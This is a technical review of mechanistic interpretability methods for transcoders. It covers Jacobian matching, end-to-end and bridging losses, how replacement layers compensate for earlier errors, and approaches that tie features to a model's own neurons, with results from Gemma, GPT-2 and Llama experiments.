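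Derivatives at the training inputs also give little information about other regions. Suppose $x_1$ is never negative in the transcoder's training data. A single feature $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ then matches both the value and the slope of the absolute-value function on every example where $x_1$ is positive. At $x_1=-1$ it gives 0 instead of 1, because the second neuron was never active in the training data. Czarnecki and colleagues proved more generally that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of values and derivatives there, some ReLU network matches them all. The theorem doesn't require the network to be small or sparse, so a real transcoder has less freedom, but a perfect match on the training data still doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere.

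### The missing test on a language model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, presents Jacobian matching as a proposed solution that forces a transcoder to learn a more similar computation. "Forces" overstates the evidence. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language-model transcoder trained with this loss. Olah mentions colleagues who were pursuing the connection to real models, but his note doesn't cover that work. The loss's effect on reconstruction, L0 and interpretability in a language model is therefore unknown.

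Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is a natural place to start, because researchers have already measured the alignment of its neurons and transcoders. The test would compare transcoders trained with and without the loss at the same L0. Alignment could not be the main result, since the new transcoder would have been trained on it almost directly. Interventions of realistic size would be more informative, and it isn't clear how well alignment predicts their effects, because Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only the response to infinitesimal changes. A transcoder could improve its alignment from 0.3 to 0.45 by copying more of the MLP's superposition tail, yet suppressing one of its features might predict the original model's behaviour no better than before.

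## Do losses on intermediate activations enforce the original steps or teach compensation?

Ordinary transcoder training already compares intermediate activations, because each transcoder is trained to reproduce its MLP's output. Olah argues that this limits how far the mechanism can diverge from the original, since only one transcoder nonlinearity separates one correct state from the next.

The argument is incomplete for CLTs because the loss doesn't depend on which layer's features produced an output. In the Boolean toy network, the CLT matched both layers exactly but attributed the second layer's result to the wrong features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this as rewriting a multi-hop circuit as a sum of single-hop ones. Weighting the same activation losses more heavily can't correct the error, since they are already zero.

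Researchers have proposed further losses mainly because small errors in each layer add up. Some of these losses improve the replacement model's predictions but move its individual layers further from the original MLPs.

### Training on the final prediction

*DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders. The transcoders' individual normalised errors ranged from 0.001 to 0.30, but even small errors can compound over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement. *DifFRACT* therefore also compares whole generated images on 512 prompts. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly test language-model replacements as a whole, because a replacement model should explain behaviour without relying on the original.

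One response is to train on the final prediction directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for SAEs. Let $h_k$ be the original residual stream at layer $k$ and $P$ the original distribution over next tokens. Let $\hat h_k$ and $\hat P$ be the same quantities after an SAE at layer $l$ has replaced the activations there. The three losses they compared are

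$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{local}} &= \lVert \hat h_l-h_l\rVert^2+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1\\
L_{\text{e2e}} &= \text{KL}(P,\hat P)+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1\\
L_{\text{e2e+down}} &= \text{KL}(P,\hat P)+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat h_k-h_k\rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

Here $z$ contains the feature activations, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ are constants. The end-to-end loss, $L_{\text{e2e}}$, has no reconstruction term. The last loss adds the errors at every layer after the SAE, because Braun and colleagues worried that an SAE could reach the right prediction in an unusual way, such as by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else.

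For layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they picked three SAEs that raised the prediction loss by similar amounts:

| Training loss | L0 | Features in use | Rise in CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end and downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

End-to-end training needed fewer than half as many active features, but the activations after the SAE were much further from the originals. SAEs trained this way with different random seeds also learned quite different features. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of features can give the same predictions in different ways.

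Part of the difference between routes is only scale. Excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAE's output was on average 31% as long as the original activation, compared with 92% for the local SAE. Each later layer normalises its input, which cancels most of the shrinkage. However, later layers still add outputs of roughly the usual size to a much smaller stream, so new information makes up a larger share of it. Normalising the activations before comparing them greatly improved the match, but the end-to-end SAE still did worst.

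Adding the downstream term fixed most of this. Errors in later layers fell almost to the level of the local SAE, and the features became consistent across seeds. Automated interpretability scores were no lower than for local SAEs with a similar L0. The main drawback was that the two end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

A shorter procedure gets much the same benefit. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) first trains an SAE on reconstruction alone, then briefly fine-tunes it on both objectives:

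$$L=\tfrac12\big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\alpha\,\text{KL}\big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\text{KL}+10^{-8}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ gives the two terms equal size. It must be held constant when computing the gradient, because otherwise the second term would equal the first. Fine-tuning on KL alone worsened reconstruction. The paper also attributes this to the many plausible routes through the model. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applied KL fine-tuning to skip transcoders and found that it can improve predictions when the transcoder is in place.

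In the SAE experiments, every layer after the SAE keeps its original weights. But in a replacement model, all the MLPs are transcoders, so a later one can learn to correct an earlier one's errors.

### Transcoders outside their training regime

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this happens by training PLTs and CLTs on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used the KL divergence of the final prediction as the loss, with no loss on intermediate activations. The transcoders averaged 8, 16 or 32 active features per token in each layer. The researchers trained one group of transcoders in the clean-input regime and another in the error-propagating regime, where each transcoder also receives the errors of earlier ones. They trained a third group, containing only PLTs, one at a time with the other three MLPs left in place.

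The team then tested each group in the regimes it had not been trained in. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for PLTs. Its last row is a baseline that splits the model's own weight matrices into parts instead of training new layers.

| Training | Same regime | Different regime |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 when errors propagate |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 on clean inputs |
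| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| Weight decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The original model has a loss of 2.71, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. A rise of 0.18 increases that number to 18, and a rise of 2.9 to 3.5 increases it to between 270 and 500. CLTs showed the same pattern, and across both architectures the loss rose 3 to 20 times as much in the wrong regime as in the right one.

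A transcoder that imitates its MLP should do better with cleaner inputs. The PLTs trained in the error-propagating regime did far worse with them, so they must have learned to depend on the errors. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that each PLT had learned to account for both its MLP's real computation and the systematic errors of earlier transcoders. They call this compensation rather than a faithful approximation of the original model.

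The failure in the other direction needs a slightly different explanation, because transcoders in the clean-input regime never read one another's errors during training. Their shared loss is a more likely cause than unfamiliar inputs, since the PLTs trained one at a time had also read only clean activations, and their loss rose by at most 0.99 when all four were in place. If one transcoder writes something extra and a later one subtracts it, the final prediction is unaffected, so the KL loss doesn't keep either one close to its own MLP. Once errors propagate, the transcoders in between read a stream that contains the extra part.

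PLTs trained one at a time can't split the computation in this way, and their errors seem to roughly add up. Four times the average rise in cross-entropy for one layer is 0.52 to 0.76, not far below the 0.56 to 0.99 that the team measured for all four together. Cross-entropy doesn't add exactly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these transcoders interfere with one another much less.

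The experiment shows that training on the final prediction alone leads to compensation. It doesn't show how much of that compensation an intermediate loss would prevent, because it neither tested transcoders with the usual local loss in the three regimes nor added a downstream term to the KL loss.

### The arithmetic of compensation

A model with two layers and a single number in its residual stream shows how compensation arises. Suppose each original layer adds a copy of its input to the stream, so an input of $x$ becomes $2x$ after layer 1 and $4x$ after layer 2. If the sparse replacement for layer 1 adds only $0.5x$, layer 2 receives $1.5x$ instead of $2x$.

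A faithful replacement for layer 2 would add $1.5x$, giving $3x$. To reach the correct output of $4x$, the replacement has to add $2.5x$, which is 5/3 times its input. The final output is then correct, but layer 2 no longer does what the original layer does. The table shows the output of both versions in each regime.

| Layer 2 adds | Errors propagate | Clean inputs | Only layer 2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
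| 1 × its input (faithful) | $3x$ | $3.5x$ | $4x$ |
| 5/3 × its input (compensating) | $4x$ | $4.83x$ | $5.33x$ |

The compensating version does better than the faithful version only in the setting it was trained in. Replacing layer 2 alone is the clearest test, because the faithful version's output is then exactly right and the compensating version's output is a third too large.

A downstream loss on $\hat h_2$ doesn't remove the incentive to compensate. Its target is $h_2=4x$, the state of a model that made no error in layer 1, so layer 2 still minimises the loss by adding $2.5x$ to $1.5x$. The loss does help indirectly, because it also covers $\hat h_1$ and so penalises layer 1's error, which leaves less for layer 2 to correct. But wherever sparsity prevents a perfect reconstruction, a loss on the replacement's own hidden states trains each layer to correct errors in its input, which the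 original MLP can't do.

The local loss avoids this because it trains the second transcoder to map the clean input $2x$ to the MLP's own output, also $2x$. But the transcoder never trains on the inputs it will receive inside the replacement model.

### Less agreement between seeds

End-to-end training also makes the learned features less repeatable across random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each kind of transcoder with different seeds, matched each feature with the most similar one in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

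| | Local loss | End-to-end loss |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| CLTs | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The weight decomposition, which also trains on final outputs, scored 0.48 to 0.52. Its vectors scored about 0.13 before training, a rough estimate of chance similarity.

A drop of this size makes sense if many combinations of transcoders give the same predictions. In this model, the local loss fixes 768 numbers at each of four layers, or 3,072 per token. The final prediction depends only on the last residual stream vector, so matching it fixes at most 768. The rest can vary, so different training runs can divide the computation among the transcoders differently. Braun and colleagues found the same drop in agreement in SAEs, and adding their downstream term reversed it.

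However, agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that reproducing hidden activations perfectly would mean also reproducing "superposition noise", small values that have no effect on the prediction. This noise is the same in every run, so two transcoders could agree partly because both fitted it. The scores of 0.81 and 0.61 may therefore overstate how much of the mechanism they found.

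End-to-end training also reduced interpretability in transcoders. PLTs and CLTs trained with an end-to-end loss scored lower in intruder detection than those trained with a local loss. In SAEs, however, end-to-end training with a downstream term didn't reduce interpretability. The studies used different tests, and the transcoders had no downstream term, so either could explain the difference.

### Passing activations from one model to the other

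A bridging loss tests each part of the replacement model alongside parts of the original. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained a transformer with mostly zero weights to follow an ordinary transformer layer by layer, using small learned maps, called bridges, to translate activations between the two. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) adapted the loss to transcoders in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. Their replacement shares its residual stream with the original, so it needs no bridges.

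Let $M^\ell$ be the original model's layer $\ell$, including attention, and $\hat M^\ell$ its replacement. The two bridging losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{r\to t}&=\sum_{\ell}\text{KL}\big(P,\,(M^{L}\circ\dots\circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat h_\ell)\big)\\
L_{t\to r}&=\sum_{\ell}\text{KL}\big(P,\,(\hat M^{L}\circ\dots\circ \hat M^{\ell+1})(h_\ell)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first runs the replacement up to layer $\ell$ and passes its activations through the rest of the original, or target, model. The second starts with the original and finishes with the replacement. Hu and colleagues gave both losses the same weight as the KL divergence of the full replacement and a normalised error on hidden states,

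$$L_{\text{hidden}}=\sum_\ell\frac{\lVert\hat h_\ell-h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}$$

They also added an L1 sparsity penalty. Computing the bridging losses at every layer would take a lot of compute, so at each training step they pick one layer at random as the crossing point. On average, this means running about half of each model a second time.

In the two-layer example, the first bridging path feeds $1.5x$ into the original layer 2, which outputs $3x$. Only a better layer 1 can correct that error. The second path feeds $2x$ into the compensating layer 2, which outputs $5.33x$, so its loss penalises the compensation. Suppose layer 1 can't improve, and the loss is the squared output error, with equal weight on the full replacement and the second bridging path. The best multiplier for layer 2 then falls from 1.67 to 1.24. The bridging loss reduces compensation here but can't eliminate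 it, because some compensation still lowers the full replacement's error.

### What the adapters achieved

Hu and colleagues used these losses to study what reasoning training changes in a model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. An adapter is a transcoder that runs beside the earlier model's MLP and learns only the difference that fine-tuning made:

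$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx\text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x)$$

Each of the 28 layers had one adapter with 8,192 features. The team trained five versions of the full set, with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer. The sparsest version therefore uses about three features per token in the whole network.

The main baseline was a hybrid with the fine-tuned model's attention layers and the earlier model's MLPs. Its most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's in 28.5% of cases. Adding the sparsest adapters reduced this to 13.6%, and adding the densest reduced it to 9.2%. Training the MLPs directly on the same data resulted in 8.5%. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning.

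In long answers, the sparsest adapters fell into repetitive text most often. This happened in about 12% of responses for the two sparsest adapters, 3.3% for the densest adapters and 0.2% for the fine-tuned model. The features were about as interpretable as neurons. Given a feature's strongest examples, a language model could identify the texts that activated it with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.80 for neurons. With a random sample of activating texts, accuracy for the features was 0.69 to 0.73.

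To look for compensation, Hu and colleagues replaced only the first few layers, the last few, or a single layer of the fine-tuned model with adapter layers. The predictions were always closer to the original model's than when they replaced all 28 layers, and improved steadily as they restored more original layers. If later adapter layers had been correcting earlier ones, giving them correct activations should have made the predictions worse. The team takes the results as a sign that each adapter layer approximates its own target layer.

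But two of these three tests are close to the training objective. Replacing the first few layers follows exactly the path in $L_{r\to t}$, and replacing the last few follows the path in $L_{t\to r}$. Only the third test, which replaces a single middle layer and so switches from the original to the adapter and back, uses a path that wasn't in training. It's a fairly easy test, because one replaced layer contributes only its own error.

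An ablation that removed the bridging losses is more informative. The error on hidden states stayed very low, but the predictions of the partly replaced models became substantially worse, especially when adapters replaced the last few layers. Hu and colleagues say the bridging loss helps adapter outputs work with the layers after them. That explanation fits the case where the original layers come last. When the adapters come last, they receive the original model's activations, so their poor performance suggests that they had adjusted to the output of earlier adapters. This result matches the two-layer example's prediction for a loss on hidden states, and it's the best evidence so far that such a loss doesn't prevent compensation.

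These results may not carry over to full transcoders. An adapter leaves a real MLP in place and has to reproduce only what fine-tuning changed. Hu and colleagues cite 20 to 200 active features as typical for reconstructing a whole MLP, so a full transcoder has a harder task and leaves more error for later layers to correct. The study also covered only one pair of models.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence from interventions on their sparse model. They found an activation that records whether a string in code opened with a single or a double quotation mark. When they changed it and carried the change across the bridge to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second intervention, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both interventions test whether an internal value has the same role in the two models,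 which comparing final predictions cannot do, but Gao and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

### Mixing regimes during training

The bridging losses cover only a few of the possible mixtures of original and replaced layers. A network with $L$ layers has $2^L$ such mixtures. The 28-layer model has about 268 million, of which 54 switch exactly once between original and replaced. Gao and colleagues describe the bridging losses as a first-order approximation to training on every mixture.

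A simple way to sample the combinations would be to have each layer randomly use its transcoder or the original MLP at each training step, so that no transcoder could rely on a particular error being present. Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model has only 16 combinations, so it would be possible to train on all of them. They didn't train transcoders on a mixture, but the stability of the weight decomposition hints that this would work. Its training removes random parts of random weight matrices, which covers situations similar to both the clean-input and error-propagating regimes. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one reason for its stability, but they consider it more fundamental that the parts come from the model's own weights. The result therefore doesn't show what mixed training would do by itself.

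Mixed training would probably worsen the main reported figures. With 16 active features per layer, the best clean-input PLTs raised the loss by 0.23 in their own regime, compared with 0.42 for the weight decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this gap as an expected consequence of faithfulness, since a model that is allowed to correct for a known pattern of errors will outperform one that is not.

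Another option is to change the target. A transcoder inside the replacement model could learn to match what the original MLP would do with the same flawed input $\hat x^\ell$:

$$\sum_\ell\big\lVert T^\ell(\hat x^\ell)-\text{MLP}^\ell(\hat x^\ell)\big\rVert^2$$

In the two-layer example, this gives layer 2 a multiplier of exactly 1. The full model would be less accurate, with an output of $3x$ instead of $4x$, but the shortfall would come from layer 1, where the mistake occurred. Training must treat $\hat x^\ell$ as fixed when computing the gradient, or earlier transcoders could learn to produce inputs that are easy to imitate. The loss requires one extra pass through each original MLP. It resembles training on noisy inputs, which approximates Jacobian matching, except that the disturbances are the replacement's own errors instead of random noise. None of the experiments above used this loss.

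CLTs complicate all of these methods. In the error-propagating regime, early features read the inputs with the least error, so a shortcut from an early layer avoids errors that a later feature would read. Training in that regime could therefore encourage shortcuts. A bridging loss might discourage them if it dropped every write that crosses from one model to the other. Passing the Boolean network's correct first-layer output to the CLT's second layer would then give the wrong answer, because the CLT has no active features there. But the same rule would penalise a feature that two layers really build together, and so push the CLT towards PLTs, as layer-by-layer Jacobian matching does. Hu and colleagues' adapters write only to their own layer, so their results don't show whether the benefit would outweigh this drawback.

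## Can features be tied to the network's own neurons?

A transcoder's features can read and write along any direction, although the MLP it imitates has its own neurons with known weights. Several proposals therefore tie features to those neurons during training. In tests on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, tying them turned many features into near-copies of neurons and worsened reconstruction only slightly, but it hardly improved Jacobian alignment. The approach also assumes that neurons are sensible units of computation, and the evidence for that is mixed.

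### Features that copy a neuron

Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

$$a_i=\sigma(g_i)\,u_i,\qquad g_i=W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}x,\quad u_i=W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}x$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. For a strongly active neuron, $a_i$ is therefore close to $g_iu_i$, and its gradient is close to $u_iW_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}+g_iW_{\text{up}}^{(i)}$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, the gradient points along the sum of the two weight vectors when $u_i$ is positive and along their difference when $u_i$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two units, one for each sign of $u_i$, and use the sum as the encoder direction for the positive unit and the difference for the negative unit. The 10,240 neurons in one layer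 of Gemma 3 4B give 20,480 units.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. The threshold varies because the gap between these features and the rest varies between transcoders. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 9% of the features in a public transcoder pass the lower threshold, but they account for 64% of all feature activations.

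These features account for almost all of the transcoder's Jacobian alignment. By themselves they match the whole transcoder's score of about 0.3, while the other features reach only about 0.05.

The low score suggests that most of the other features are not simple combinations of active neurons, because a feature that combines several neurons would not necessarily score this badly. Suppose four neurons with perpendicular weights are equally active. A feature that reads and writes an equal mixture of all four has a cosine of 0.5 with their joint Jacobian, the same as a feature that copies just one of them.

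Shabalin and Piotrowski found two further differences between neuron features and the others. They trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds and looked for features that appeared in both. In transcoders with 65,000 features, about 13,000 reappeared, including 9,600 neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, 22,000 reappeared, including 10,500 neuron features. Neuron features also moved furthest from their random starting weights. Their encoders ended up almost perpendicular to their starting directions, while the other features kept a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs.

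These two findings are partly linked. Suppose two runs learn the same encoder direction, but each encoder also keeps a cosine of $c$ with its own random start. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the two encoders have a cosine of about $1-c^2$ with each other. When $c$ exceeds 0.55, as it does for many non-neuron features, this falls below the 0.7 needed for a match. The remaining similarity to the random start also reduces a feature's similarity to any neuron, so the definition of a neuron feature partly selects for features that have moved away from their start. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that this makes a definition based on weights unreliable.

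Both findings come from TopK transcoders and depend on that training method. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred across seeds, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching a neuron, and nobody has explained what they represent. Most of the transcoder's active features also moved well away from their starting weights, whether or not they resembled neurons.

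An experiment on addition gives another reason not to dismiss features that don't align closely with neurons. Addition in Llama 3.1 8B depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output, 63 of them closely aligned with those neurons. Removing the contributions of these 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artifacts of training because removing their contributions had no noticeable effect. But removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, about 45 percentage points below the result of removing the 63 alone. This suggests that the 24 do contribute, perhaps as a backup for the neuron-aligned features.

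An MLP trained only on the original's inputs and outputs doesn't reliably recover its neurons, even with the right architecture. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B with the same number of neurons, so an exact copy was possible. The FVU fell to 0.023, but only 73% of the original neurons had a match above 0.7. With half as many neurons, 28% had a match. This is a reason to tie features to neurons during training instead of relying on better reconstruction to do so.

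### Three ways to make the connection

Neuron initialisation changes only the starting weights. Each feature's encoder starts along the direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with 10% random noise so that features with the same neuron can diverge. Each decoder starts at zero. With 262,144 features and 20,480 neuron directions, about 13 features start near each direction on average.

Most encoders stay near their starting direction. With neuron initialisation, 92% had a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% with random starting weights. Training reached the same loss sooner and left fewer features permanently inactive. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, and only a few of them process each token. Neuron initialisation raised the share of neuron features in one such model from 15.8% to 30.7%.

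A neuron feature transcoder (NFT) makes the connection part of the architecture. Every feature has a parent neuron and can be active only when that parent is among the most active neurons. For a transcoder with 32 active features, the selection has four steps:

1. The original MLP's neurons are computed, and the 64 most active remain as possible parents.
2. Each parent has 16 features, which gives 1,024 candidates.
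3. Only the four strongest features of each parent remain, at most 256 in total.
4. The 32 strongest of these become the active features.

Each feature's encoder also includes its parent neuron's direction, multiplied by a learned factor. The parent's direction sets the general condition for the feature to be active, and the learned part of the encoder can narrow this to one of the parent's meanings. Skipping the features of inactive neurons could in principle make this step about 160 times faster, but memory bandwidth limits the actual speedup to about a factor of two.

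The sparse neuron reconstruction loss (SNRL) allows a feature to combine several neurons. Training starts from neuron initialisation and adds a term that compares each feature with a mixture of four neurons. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the encoder and decoder of feature $j$, and let $N_i^{\text{enc}}$ and $N_i^{\text{dec}}$ be the directions of neuron $i$. The loss first measures their similarities:

$$s_{ji}^{\text{enc}}=\cos(e_j,N_i^{\text{enc}}),\qquad s_{ji}^{\text{dec}}=\cos(d_j,N_i^{\text{dec}})$$

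It then selects the set $\mathcal{S}_j$ of four neurons with the largest $|s_{ji}^{\text{enc}}|+|s_{ji}^{\text{dec}}|$. Using the same four neurons for both sides keeps what the feature reads connected to what it writes. The similarities serve as the weights of the mixture:

$$c_j^{\text{enc}}=\cos\Big(e_j,\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}_j}s_{ji}^{\text{enc}}N_i^{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad c_j^{\text{dec}}=\cos\Big(d_j,\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}_j}s_{ji}^{\text{dec}}N_i^{\text{dec}}\Big)$$

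The additional term rewards features that are close to their mixtures:

$$L_{\text{SNRL}}=-\lambda\sum_j\big(c_j^{\text{enc}}+c_j^{\text{dec}}\big),\qquad \lambda=0.05$$

This loss doesn't favour a real mixture over a copy of one neuron. If the neuron directions are perpendicular and equally long, $c_j^{\text{enc}}$ is the square root of the sum of the four squared similarities. A feature with a similarity of 0.9 to one neuron and 0 to the other three scores 0.9, and so does a feature with a similarity of 0.45 to each of the four. Since every encoder starts along a single neuron, many features will probably stay there.

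### A small gain in alignment

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the three interventions with an ordinary TopK transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features here are those above the 0.6 threshold.

| Transcoder | Active features | Neuron features | FVU | KL | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32 | 8% | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialisation | 32 | 30% | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
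| NFT | 32 | 44% | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| SNRL | 32 | 67% | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Baseline | 64 | – | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |

Unlike Jacobian matching, none of the interventions trains on derivatives, so alignment is a fair test of them. Neuron initialisation gives the best result, only 0.013 above the baseline. Allowing 64 active features, without any connection to neurons, raises alignment by 0.051 and also improves FVU and KL, but it doubles the number of features to read on every token. The comparison doesn't include the interventions with 64 active features, so we don't know whether the two gains would add together.

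All three interventions worsened reconstruction, by 0.014 to 0.026 in FVU. SNRL also raised KL, but neuron initialisation and the NFT lowered it by about 10%, which fits the earlier finding that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter to the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether these results hold for other layers or models. The three interventions' alignment scores are also so close that their order may not be meaningful.

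SNRL produced eight times as many neuron features as the baseline but barely changed alignment, even though neuron features account for nearly all of it. This is partly because a feature needs only a moderate resemblance to a neuron to pass the threshold. The similarity between two rank-one matrices is the product of their encoder and decoder similarities, so a feature with a cosine of 0.6 on each side has a similarity of only 0.36 to its neuron's contribution to the Jacobian. Several features may also copy the same neuron. In an NFT, the 32 active features can come from as few as eight parents, and four near-copies of one neuron add little to what one copy would contribute.

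The interventions did not improve interpretability and may have slightly reduced it. For each of 50 neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the transcoder features closest to the neuron to cluster the texts that activated it. A language model was then given ten texts from each of two clusters and asked which cluster another text belonged to. Its accuracy was 93.7% with the baseline and 91.8% to 92.7% with the interventions.

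In a harder version, top-neuron matching, the model was given texts that activated the four other neurons closest to each cluster, instead of texts from the cluster itself. If a cluster corresponds to a small combination of neurons, those texts should be enough to identify it. Accuracy was 73.1% with the baseline, 62.9% with neuron initialisation, 59.8% with the NFT and 65.7% with SNRL, where guessing would give 50%. K-means clustering of the neuron activations, without a transcoder, reached 76.4%.

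SNRL is meant to build features from four neurons, but it seems to have moved them towards one. In the baseline, at least one of a feature's second- to fourth-closest neurons was among the 128 most active neurons 77% of the time the feature was active. With SNRL, this fell to 57%, while the figure for the closest neuron rose from 64% to 71%. A loss that penalised similarity to a single neuron, or fixed the four weights in advance, might preserve the mixtures better.

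### Rewarding features that follow neuron activity

The interventions above compare weights or restrict when a feature can be active. Lange and colleagues suggested comparing activity instead, with a loss that rewards features whose activations correlate with those of neurons in the same layer. They haven't specified a formula or tested the idea, but their Boolean network shows how it could work.

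In that network, a CLT reproduced the answer with four early features, each active on only one of the 16 inputs. Each early neuron is active on four inputs. If features and neurons are treated as on or off, an early shortcut feature has a correlation of about 0.45 with the neurons it overlaps, compared with 1 for a feature that copies a neuron. A strong enough reward would therefore make the CLT copy the four early neurons. The CLT would then need a second-layer feature to compute the final answer, which would restore the missing second step, because the answer is an AND of the two XORs and no weighted sum of the four early neurons can produce it.

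The reward would have to apply to every neuron that matters. Otherwise, a CLT could score well by copying a few easy neurons many times. A larger problem is that rewarding correlation discourages specific features. If a feature is active on a fraction $r$ of the occasions when a rarely active neuron is active, and never otherwise, their correlation is about $\sqrt{r}$. A feature that isolates one of a neuron's ten equally common meanings would have a correlation of only 0.32. The reward would therefore favor features that cover all ten meanings, which would undo the separation that transcoders are supposed to provide. It would also discourage features that several layers build together, as layer-by-layer Jacobian matching would.

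### Are neurons the right units?

Tying features to neurons makes sense only if neurons do separate jobs, and some language-model circuits can be described with surprisingly few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept the most important neurons and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, which is roughly the number of SAE features needed. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neuron activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

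Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat version of the model gets from Dallas to Austin. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions fitted steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the neurons for the general concept of a state did not alter the top prediction. The result shows that some neurons have clear roles in a two-step calculation, but Arora and colleagues selected these neurons by hand, and they say a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

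Most transcoder features nevertheless write in directions that no single neuron uses. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the decoder directions of 16,384 transcoder features with the output directions of neurons in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. It found that 66% of the features had a cosine below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3.2% had a cosine above 0.9 with one. If neuron directions were perpendicular, a feature with every cosine below 0.3 would have to combine at least 12 neurons, because an equal mixture of $n$ neurons has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. Real neuron directions overlap, so 12 is only a rough guide, but a loss that allows each feature only four neurons would probably rule out many of these features.

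Ye and colleagues consider two explanations for the mismatch. The transcoder may have separated neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the MLP doesn't have. They judged that 28% of a sample of the unmatched features represented recognisable concepts, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because SAEs can find interpretable features even in a transformer with random weights.

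A single neuron can have more than one meaning for a transcoder to separate. *NeuronScope* (2026) analyses the texts that activate one neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B and finds several distinct clusters of meaning. A replacement that copied this neuron exactly would be faithful, but a researcher reading its graph would still have to work out which meaning applied to a given prompt.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found an example where a transcoder seems to combine neurons into more specific features. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features that were active only on "red", and their decoders resembled combinations of neurons. One decoder had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the "red"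 and "transparent" neuron alone and 0.85 with a mixture of four neurons. For another, the similarities were 0.58 and 0.78. The mixture has a narrower meaning because text about red things activates both the first neuron and the colour neuron, while text about transparency activates only the first. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this single case as preliminary evidence.

Bigrams, pairs of words such as "social security", are a harder case for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each bigram, they chose the single feature or neuron that detected it best, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the bigram. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. Classifiers that read neuron activations still detected the bigrams almost perfectly, so the activations contain the information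 even though the bigrams don't have their own neurons.

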